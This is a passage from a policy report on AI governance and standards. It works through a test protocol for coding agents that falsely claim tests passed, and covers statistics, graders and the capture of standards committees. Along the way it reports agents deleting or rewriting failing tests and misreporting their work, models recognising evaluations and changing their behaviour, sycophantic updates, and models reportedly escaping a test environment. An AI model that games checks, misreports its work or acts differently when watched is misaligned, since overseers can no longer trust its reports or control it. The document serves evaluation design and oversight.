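The AI Office can object to a company's choice, so the Code is stricter in practice than 42001 if the office has the staff and confidence to use that power. The chapter also sets some minimums. A company must design its security measures to stop at least outside criminals and its own insiders, and it must report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control, within five days of learning of it.

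Outside evaluators normally have to test the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office reads the companies' reports and can demand documents or test a model itself. It gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that general enforcement of the Act began that day. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €40 billion risks up to €1.2 billion.

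Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code. A company that has not signed the Code must show that it meets its duties in some other way. Signing helps, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

The Code is public, but companies send their full safety reports only to the AI Office. They must publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

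Some of the Code's wording is still unsettled. Commitment 8 requires a company to divide responsibility for risk among people who oversee, own and monitor it, and people who check the others' work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to interpret this requirement and supplies a detailed checklist. It appeared in October, more than a year after companies began signing the Code.

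### Secret benchmarks and public pledges

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 relies on classified benchmarks to measure the cyber abilities of frontier models. The framework that goes with them is also unpublished. The government controls both, and no standards committee has voted on either.

A government could publish what its tests measure, how it counts results and what score triggers action, and keep only the tasks classified. There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A published set of hacking tasks would soon end up in training data, after which a high score might show only that a model had seen the answers. Publishing the tasks could also show attackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. Exam boards face the first problem every year, and they solve it by keeping the next paper secret while publishing the syllabus, the marking rules and past papers.

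Without that, the public cannot tell whether the benchmarks are demanding, because a pass mark that no model could fail would look the same as one that had kept a model off the market. Only people with security clearance could repeat the test, and a developer that disputed its result could not ask an independent laboratory to check it.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, of September 2026, is a pledge, so it binds its signatories only as far as somebody holds them to it. An earlier pledge shows the difficulty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, nobody had the job of checking them, and some companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publication.

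American law gives public pledges a little force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a promise to act responsibly over a promise to stop training at a stated score, which is easier to enforce.

### These rules on the four-part test

| Requirement | Names a harm | Limit the maker cannot choose | Check | Fails a wanted product |
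|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In general terms | No | Mostly the provider's own assessment | No |
| Accuracy (AI Act, Article 15) | In general terms | No | Tests against the declared figure | Only if it misses that figure |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images | Yes | Yes | Regulators | Yes |
| Frontier frameworks (SB 53) | Yes | No | Attorney general, against the developer's own text | Only by the developer's own thresholds |
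| Safety chapter of the EU Code | Yes | In part | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Possibly |
| Cyber benchmarks (order 14409) | Yes | Unpublished | Classified | Unpublished |

The ban on sexual images is the only demanding safety requirement in the table, and legislators wrote it themselves. It was an unusually easy case because the victims were identifiable, an inspector can recognise the forbidden output on sight, and few established companies wanted to defend the apps in public. Loss of control has none of these advantages. Nobody can point to a victim in advance, and a model that behaves well in a hundred tests may behave differently in use. A legislator who wanted to ban models that escape human control would first need a reliable way to identify them.

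## Writing an AI evaluation protocol as a standard

Before a committee could set a limit on a dangerous behaviour, it would need an evaluation protocol that measures the behaviour the same way every time. A narrow behaviour is a better place to start than loss of control, because people do not agree on what a test for loss of control should count. For example, coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run programs, sometimes tell users that a program's tests passed when they failed.

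A bank that believes the report may deploy a faulty payment system. The behaviour also matters for alignment, because people cannot oversee an agent that misreports its own work.

### What to count

Suppose the standard defines a run as one attempt at one task, from the user's request to the agent's final message. A false report is a final message that would lead a reasonable user to believe the tests passed, when they fail on a rerun. An agent may delete the failing test and truthfully report that all the others pass. The tester can catch this by rerunning the original tests on a clean copy of the program. Another agent may write that the tests "should now pass" without having run them. The committee would have to decide whether this counts as a false report, because two laboratories that treat it differently will publish different rates for the same agent.

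The committee must also decide whether to measure hidden failures as a share of all tasks or of failed tasks. Suppose an agent's code fails the tests in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the agent hides 5 of those failures. It misreports 0.5% of all tasks and 5% of failed tasks. Its successor writes better code, fails only 20 of 1,000 tasks and hides 2 of those failures. The rate drops to 0.2% of all tasks but doubles to 10% of failed tasks.

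Customers might reasonably prefer the successor, but the rate per failure is better evidence of how the agent behaves when it fails. A test can measure that rate by using only impossible tasks, such as writing a program that must pass contradictory tests. An honest agent would then report a failure on every run, so every run counts toward the rate.

### Tasks, settings and effort

The tasks must be new to the model, because a model trained on them may have learned to be honest only about those particular failures.

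Testers also need separate tasks for practice, because instructions adjusted on the final tasks will fit the quirks of those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests exploring on two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80% of the set and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. The paper comes from NAAIMES, a network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Taken literally, its percentages would require 1,000 to 1,500 tasks in all for a test with 300 final tasks, but the paper adds that the number of practice items usually matters more than the percentage.

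The same model can also give different results depending on how the tester runs it. Testers can set how much reasoning the model does before answering, and a hosting company may serve a compressed copy. Answers vary even when the "temperature" setting, which controls randomness, is zero, partly because of how servers group requests. A standard could require the tester to use the agent exactly as customers receive it, and to record the model version, the host and every setting.

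The standard must also specify how much effort the tester puts into elicitation. In tests of ability, elicitation means helping a model do its best. In this test, it would mean looking for the conditions in which the agent misreports most, such as a tight deadline or a user who has already promised the fix to a client. Radio engineers do something similar when they set a phone to full power before measuring it.

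Suppose one laboratory tries three sets of instructions and finds no false reports, while another tries 200 and finds one set that produces them 5% of the time. Without a rule on effort, a developer would hire the first laboratory. The standard could list the kinds of pressure to apply, require a minimum of, say, 40 hours of skilled work, and apply the limit on false reports to the worst instructions found. The tester should measure the rate under those instructions again on fresh tasks, since the worst of 200 results will look bad partly by chance.

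### The grader

A program can rerun the tests to check whether they pass. Deciding whether the agent's message claims that they passed requires reading it, and when there are hundreds of messages, evaluators usually have another language model do this.

NAAIMES advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. That works badly for rare behaviour. If 1% of messages are false reports, a sample of 200 contains about two, which is too few to estimate how often the grader misses them. The standard would need a set of perhaps 100 known false reports that people have collected or written, and a minimum share that the grader must catch.

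Graders also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred would flag about three in 300 runs of a perfectly honest agent, so people should read every flagged message. The answer key can be wrong too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers who test AI agents, describes grading errors in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench that made agents look overconfident about correct answers. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

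### How many runs

If the tester finds no false reports in 300 runs, the true rate may still be above zero, because a rare behaviour can fail to appear by chance.

If an agent misreports in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the runs are independent. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. With 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%. An agent that misreported 1% of the time would still produce 300 clean runs about one time in twenty.

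Runs on the same task are often not independent. A task that leads the agent to make a false report once will probably do so again, so ten runs on one task give less information than one run on each of ten tasks. Statisticians measure this with a correlation r, which is 0 when runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks and 1 when runs on the same task always agree. With m runs per task, they divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r to get the equivalent number of independent runs.

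For 30 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 runs count as about 81 independent runs, and the bound rises to 3.7%. If the grader also misses a fifth of false reports, the bound becomes 3.7% ÷ 0.8, or 4.6%.

| Test with no false reports found | Runs it is worth | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 81 | 3.7% |
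| 30 tasks, 10 runs each, grader misses a fifth | 65 | 4.6% |
| 30 tasks, 100 runs each | 98 | 3.1% |

The last row has 3,000 runs but gives a weaker result than the first. At this correlation, 30 tasks can never give more information than 100 independent runs, however often the tester repeats them.

The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because there are no failures to compare, and has to borrow a figure from an earlier model that did fail. The methods in NIST's 2026 report AI 800-3 would help. The report fits statistical models to the results of 22 AI systems on three benchmarks and separates the variation that comes from the tasks from other kinds. If no earlier figure exists, the committee could assume a correlation of 1, so that 30 tasks count as 30 runs and the bound is about 10%. Requiring one run on each of 300 tasks would be simpler.

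Repeating tasks is still useful to the developer. Princeton University researchers ran each task five times to see whether an agent failed on the same tasks every time or on different ones. A developer can investigate consistent failures one by one, but failures that vary between runs are harder to guard against.

Most benchmarks fall well short of this statistical standard. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

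### The pass limit, the report and the next test

With all of this specified, the document would still be a test method, like the sunscreen procedure. It would become a safety requirement if it added a limit, such as "the 95% upper bound on the rate of false reports shall not exceed 1%."

Applying the limit to the upper bound instead of the observed rate puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who cannot pass by running a short test. But good products can fail too. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail a 300-run test about a quarter of the time because it produced at least one false report. A longer test is fairer. If the standard requires 775 runs and allows up to three false reports, it gives the same assurance about the 1% limit, and the same agent passes 99% of the time.

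The report should cover every attempt, including failed ones. If a developer tests twenty versions of an agent on 300 runs each, and every version has a true failure rate of exactly 1%, each has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one version shows none is 63%. A developer that publishes only that result will appear to have met the limit. One defence is preregistration, in which the tester records the plan before starting. The report should also give the instructions tried, the grader's catch rate, and the full logs or a way for an assessor to read them.

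The result applies only to the version tested, so the standard could require a new test when the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools. It could also require retesting at fixed intervals in case the hosting company has changed something. An automated test with 300 runs might take hours, so retesting should be less of a burden than it is for encryption modules, although it would need fresh tasks.

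### Limits too small to test

Suppose the committee wants no more than one false report in 10,000 runs. The formula gives 30,000 clean runs, each on a different task. With ten runs per task, a correlation of 0.3 and the grader that misses a fifth of false reports, the committee would need 138,750 clean runs on 13,875 tasks. At $2 per run, the test would cost about $280,000, which a large developer can afford. Finding 13,875 good tasks that no model has seen would be much harder.

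SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level for machinery, starts at the same figure, one failure in 10,000 demands, and goes down to one in 100,000. Demonstrating the lower rate would take 300,000 runs without a failure. For equipment in continuous use, SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. Showing that by testing takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Ten thousand copies of an agent running in parallel would need more than three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

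Engineers therefore don't rely on testing the whole system to prove such rates. They often combine protections that fail for different reasons. Suppose the platform the agent works on also reruns the original tests and shows the user the result. One set of 300 clean runs could show that the agent misreports less than 1% of failures, and another could show that the rerun misses less than 1%. If the two fail independently, the user will be misled about fewer than one in 10,000 failures.

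The platform's rerun would not be an independent check if the agent could edit the tests. Two reactor sensors that share a power supply have the same fault. For this harm, a standard requiring an independent rerun that the agent cannot alter would probably protect users better than a stricter limit on the agent.

### What the existing documents settle

The closest existing text to such a standard is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover setting objectives, running the evaluation and reporting results. NAAIMES, whose guide builds on AI 800-2, was still citing the January draft in July, and NIST does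 not appear to have published a final version.

The draft covers many parts of the worked example. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), it recommends that evaluators document what each benchmark measures, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also warns that internet access lets models look up answers. But it treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University researchers pointed this out when they asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

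There is less guidance on false reports. NAAIMES excludes tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. The coding example falls under all three exclusions. AI 800-2 covers agents and says in its introduction that many of its practices also apply to behaviour, but it focuses on measuring ability.

The more general AI 200-2 describes what NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents it as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". An organisation that didn't list honest reporting among its objectives could follow all four stages and never test for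 it.

The risk consultant Larry Marks (2026) thinks the flexibility is part of the framework's value. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, he draws on the framework's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Managers who see a passing score may stop asking what the test left out. That is a good reason not to rely on one score, but it doesn't justify having no limit. Toy makers have designed to the small-parts cylinder for decades, and it still works because the easiest way to pass is to make a part too big to swallow. An AI evaluation also needs to make safer design the easiest way to pass. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that AI evaluation should learn from aviation, where aircraft systems must reach reliability targets before they enter service, and the targets depend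 on how bad a failure would be.

SP 2400-801 concerns "uplift", or how much better people can do something with AI than without it, for example with only an internet search. In the usual design, one group gets the AI and another gets only ordinary tools. This design is useful for assessing risks such as help with weapons, but it would not detect false reports unless researchers looked for them, since people can do better overall with an agent that sometimes misleads them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft on 24 November.

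SC 42's testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, has more formal weight because one part contains requirements. Part 2, a Technical Specification, provides requirements and guidance for applying an existing software testing series to AI (ISO (2025)). Testers choose their methods according to the system's risks. The summary mentions no pass threshold, and a risk-based approach normally lets the organisation set one. Part 3, on verification and validation, offers guidance on methods such as formal proof and simulation (ISO (2026)). In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the testing company SGS, which has an interest in selling such tests, promotes the series as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

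| Document | Subject | Status | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026 | No |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmarks | Published in 2026 | No |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment | Draft of August 2026, comments closed 6 October | No |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Draft of November 2026, comments open until 22 February | No sign of one |
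| NAAIMES guide | Automated evaluation | Published in July 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI | Published in November 2025 | None in ISO's summary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Reached the approval stage in February 2026 | No, guidance only |

NIST also planned in 2025 to write a "zero draft" of a general standard on AI testing, which an American committee could propose to SC 42. In its outline, NIST ruled out detailed prescriptions because testing methods were changing quickly. Once SC 42 takes up the text, NIST will have no more influence over it than a typical contributor to a national body.

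### No agreed quantity

Cryptographers can compare attacks by counting operations, but there is no similar unit for how aligned a model is. Even narrow behaviours can be hard to define. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by rewriting the tests. GPT-5 did this on 76% of one set of tasks. On another set, stricter instructions cut its rate from well over 80% to about 1%. Neither figure is a general cheating rate for GPT-5, because the rate depends on what the user tells it.

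Averages also hide how severe failures are. An agent that returns an answer in the wrong format and one that deletes a live database each count as one failure. The letter from Princeton University, whose researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, recommends reporting the severity of failures as well as their number. But somebody has to decide how much worse one kind of failure is than another.

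When a measurement depends on an arbitrary choice, standards bodies have often settled the choice by convention. Averaging a phone's heating over one gram of tissue is no more correct than averaging it over ten, but laboratories can compare phones because they all use the same mass. A committee could likewise choose five sets of instructions, from strict to careless, and limit the rate of false reports under whichever set produces the highest rate. This would not measure alignment as a whole, just as leakage current does not measure every hazard of a toaster. Several narrow limits are still useful, as long as nobody presents them as proof that the model is safe.

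### Models that recognise tests

A limit on behaviour in tests protects people only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and a model that can recognise a test might not. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Newer models may well do better.

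A joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in the same year showed that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these thoughts from the reasoning, and rarer when they strengthened them. Some of the improvement was therefore probably due to the models recognising the tests.

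This undermines the statistics of the coding example. If an agent recognised nine in ten of the 300 runs as tests and reported honestly in all of those, only 30 runs would be evidence about its behaviour with real users, and the bound would rise from 1% to 10%. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any remarks by the model about being tested, but notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this is still an open problem.

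Car regulators faced a similar problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and use full emissions controls only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The EU kept its laboratory test and in 2017 added a test on ordinary roads using portable equipment.

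The equivalent for AI is to test on real use. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described taking past conversations, removing details that identified the users, and having a new model write its own final reply. This gives the model few clues that it is being tested. The researchers also found a kind of false reporting, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Coding sessions are harder to replay because the tester has to rebuild the user's files and tools, which companies may not want to share. Still, this is the best method available, and a standard could require a share of the 300 tasks to come from real sessions.

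### Tasks that leak

Developers train models on text from the internet, where benchmark tasks and their solutions often appear. SWE-bench Verified, once the best-known test of coding agents, uses real bugs from public projects. In 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76% on the benchmark but at most 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, which suggests that the models remembered some of the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

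If the tasks in the coding example leaked, a model couldn't memorize solutions, because the tasks are impossible, but it could learn that a certain contradictory program is a trap and that the right response is to admit failure. Even a private set can leak when a tester runs a model on its developer's servers, because the developer receives the tasks. The standard should therefore require the developer to delete the tasks or the tester to retire them.

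NIST has begun to test this way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it starts with models that handle both images and text, and models don't see the test data in advance. The launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A protocol for agents should therefore also specify how the tester seals off the environment, both to protect others and because an agent that escapes can look up the answers.

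Secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to check, as with the government's classified benchmarks. But a standard could follow the example of exam boards by publishing the rules for writing tasks, having an independent laboratory write new tasks for each round, and releasing those tasks after the round ends.

### Models that change faster than documents

In 2025 researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and tested 13 models released since 2019 on the same tasks. The length of task that the best model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. An ISO project may take 36 months, during which task length would grow about 35-fold at the seven-month rate. Tasks that were difficult when the committee chose them might be trivial by publication.

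An AI product's behaviour can change quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It admitted that it had not tested for flattery before release. The product kept the same name, so a certificate for "GPT-4o" would have appeared to cover both versions.

Greater ability does not always make a test unnecessary either. Princeton researchers found that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable, by which they meant consistent, robust and able to predict their own failures.

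But much of the protocol does not depend on the model. The formula 3/n will still hold in ten years, and so will the reasons for rerunning the original tests, planting known false reports and publishing failed attempts. A committee could put these in the standard and let a laboratory replace the tasks and the list of pressures several times a year. The pass limit could also stay the same, because it depends on what users can tolerate, not on what models can do.

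## Which features of a standards process let it carry safety requirements

A committee could adopt all of the coding protocol except the limit on false reports, because its developer members would have the same reason to vote against a limit as the lorry makers had to vote against compulsory brakes. Some committees have agreed to limits anyway. The table compares five standards that contain demanding safety requirements with two that don't, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286.

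| Standard | Outside compulsion | Measurable quantity | Separate body sets the limit | Independent testing | Balanced committee | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio exposure (C95.1) | FCC rules for phones | Power absorbed per kilogram | Partly, since the FCC chose which IEEE figure to enforce | Laboratories | Disputed | 9 to 14 years between editions |
| Reactor protection (603) | NRC licensing | None, but a yes-or-no rule | No, the NRC adopts IEEE's rule | NRC reviewers | IEEE caps each interest at a third | 1991 edition became law in 1999 |
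| Functional safety (61508) | Regulators and buyers in some industries | Chance of dangerous failure | Yes, whoever sets the SIL | Often, by paid assessors | National bodies vote | 2010 edition, next due in 2027 |
| Validated cryptography (FIPS 140) | Federal purchasing | Work needed to break a cipher | Yes, the agency that buys | Accredited laboratories | No committee vote | AES took about 5 years, ML-KEM about 8 |
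| Internet security (TLS 1.3) | None by law | None, but a yes-or-no rule | No | Of the draft, not of products | Open to anyone, no quotas | More than 4 years to draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | None | No, each organisation decides | Auditors check the organisation | National bodies vote | First edition in 2023 |
| EN 18286 | AI Act, from December 2027 | None | No, each provider decides | Mostly self-assessment | Disputed | 38 months from request to adoption |

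Compulsion is the most common feature of the demanding standards. A government agency or a large buyer backs four of the five. But compulsion is not enough by itself, because the AI Act also backs EN 18286, which sets no limit.

Three of the demanding standards rely on a quantity that engineers in different laboratories measure in the same way. The other two set pass-or-fail conditions without a number. A reactor's safety systems must survive any single failure, and a server must offer fresh keys to connect. Two competent people would usually reach the same verdict on a product under any of these five standards. Neither AI standard allows that kind of agreement about a product, because both concern how a company organises its work.

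Agreement seems easier to reach when a standard leaves others to set the limit, as IEC 61508 does. Committee members can then argue about engineering without voting for a limit on their own products.

The last two columns don't separate the strict standards from the others. NIST holds no committee vote on its encryption standards, while national bodies from many countries approved 42001. Some of the strictest standards are among the slowest. The slowness did little harm for radio exposure, because the way human bodies absorb heat hasn't changed since 1991, but AI products can change within days.

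Seven cases are too few to separate cause from effect. For example, the FCC may have been able to enforce IEEE's limit only because laboratories could already measure compliance with it.

### Compulsion without a government

TLS 1.3 is the only demanding standard in the table with no law or large buyer behind it. This is partly because IETF participants had adopted a norm at Danvers in 1995, so the banks had to argue against an established principle as well as against other participants. The IESG's power to refuse a document also helped, since it gives working groups a reason to fix weak security early.

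The norm had much less effect where products could ignore it and still connect, as with IPsec and ETSI's variant of TLS. Other people's software enforced the ban on static RSA. Someone has to impose consequences for ignoring a safety requirement, but it doesn't have to be a government.

AI developers rarely have to meet a safety standard for their products to work with other systems, because a model that deceives its users connects to their computers as easily as an honest one. Agents are the most likely exception. If the main payment companies refused agents' requests that lacked a record of what the user had approved, developers would have to support such records or lose customers. Browser makers used the same kind of power when they supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections.

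### How companies capture a committee

Making a standard compulsory also gives companies more reason to control the committee that writes it, because a company that does can use the law against its competitors. Two American antitrust cases show how companies have done this.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most American states had adopted by the 1970s. The code covers devices that cut off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler heated without water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over one of its important customers in 1971. Hydrolevel's device had a short delay so that ordinary movement of the water would not shut the boiler down.

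A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's stationery, suggested that a delay was dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though the volunteers had not acted for its benefit. The majority reasoned that liability would push standards bodies to police the people who speak in their name.

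*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the NFPA publishes and many states and cities adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code approve plastic too. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal also needed a majority at the NFPA's annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend, and told them when and how to vote, partly by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by four votes. The NFPA's board decided that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but had not broken them. The Supreme Court held that the companies did not have the immunity from antitrust law that people have when they lobby a legislature.

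The steel companies argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, and some of them may well have been worried about that. But in both cases a company presented the exclusion of a rival as a safety measure. Strictness alone is therefore poor evidence that a standard protects anybody, as Dual_EC_DRBG also showed. A large AI developer might likewise favour a $280,000 test because smaller competitors could not afford it.

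Different rules would have blocked the two schemes. ASME let one person with a stake in the outcome answer for the whole society, and a review by people without a stake would probably have caught that. The NFPA let companies buy votes at the last minute, but it now requires people to have been members for 180 days before they can vote on its standards.

### Who sits on the European AI committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, the joint committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society groups.

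According to a March 2025 questionnaire cited by the European Commission, however, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Neither figure is a complete count. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on what people posted online, and the Commission had told it that more than 200 experts were involved. Categories such as "independents" may also include consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with industry. The official list doesn't resolve the difference, because it shows only which national body appointed each expert, and consultants don't have to disclose their clients.

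The number of people on a committee may matter less than who does the work. One official told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people on a national AI committee followed the drafts and at most five wrote them. Another expert described hearing similar opinions from people of seven nationalities, who all turned out to have the same line manager. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and those bodies cast the votes. On Britain's AI committee, two of 89 members came from civil society.

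EU law also gives consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses one funded organisation each. These organisations have no vote, but they do have some influence. The one for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a committee with many industry members could still diverge from industry's preferred text when an outside authority had the power to reject that text. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some people suspected, without offering proof, that companies wanted the delay. The companies lost because the Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable.

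The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was following this work much more closely than usual. It also assesses drafts against a checklist that overlaps with the four-part test. Under the checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, other people should be able to reproduce the tests, and requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits the last criterion badly because it covers a company's procedures, but so does Article 17 of the Act, which the standard supports.

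In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, asking that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission replied that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling on access to standards did not apply. It also declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had left open whether the public interest requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

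Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she asked the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, a request the European Ombudsman announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

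The European Commission's request for the AI standards already makes CEN and CENELEC report every six months on how they include different interests, and a future request could ask for participants' affiliations too. Karen Yeung, a professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, argues that an open process would also help businesses, because they would know where they stand.

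### Separating the test from the limit

The design with the best record has a standards body define the test and somebody else set the limit. For the coding agent, a committee would define a false report and how to count them, and a regulator or large buyer would set the maximum rate at 1% or 0.1%. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, proposed something similar for capabilities, where governments could base later agreements on a common way to assess AI systems, much as ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gases support climate policy.

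A test can exist for a long time before anyone sets a limit for its results. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) note in *Repurposing the Wheel*, a report from the think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the American workplace regulator OSHA can take 10 to 12 years to make a rule. A purchasing requirement could set a limit sooner.

The committee can also influence the outcome through its definitions. Under a 1% limit, the successor agent in the coding example passes if the committee counts false reports as a share of all tasks and fails if it counts them as a share of failed tasks. A regulator that receives only the finished method might not notice that the committee's definition determined the result, so its staff need to follow the drafting, as the Commission's staff do in JTC 21.

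### Documents that expire

ISO already asks committees to review a Technical Specification within three years, instead of the usual five for a full standard. An expiry date would go further, because the document would lapse unless somebody made the case for keeping it. If Dual_EC_DRBG had expired in 2009, NIST would have had to justify keeping it two years after Microsoft's researchers described the possible trapdoor.

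But expiry can remove a good limit as easily as a bad one. If a limit lapses while its replacement is stuck in committee, the companies it constrains benefit from delay. It would be safer to let only the test tasks expire and keep the limit in force until the committee or regulator replaces it. Narayanan and colleagues also recommend that American agencies set up processes for re-testing AI systems as they change.

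### Secret tasks and outside laboratories

Accredited laboratories could keep the test tasks confidential, but they would depend on fees from the developers they test, and a developer could look for the most lenient laboratory. Narayanan and colleagues suggest using accreditation bodies to ensure that certifiers judge in the same way.

The accreditor could check this by sending the same agent to two laboratories. Suppose one finds two false reports in 300 runs and the other finds twelve. If both were measuring the same rate, a gap that large would appear only about one time in 80, so the accreditor should look into how each laboratory ran its test.

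### Who should write the first draft

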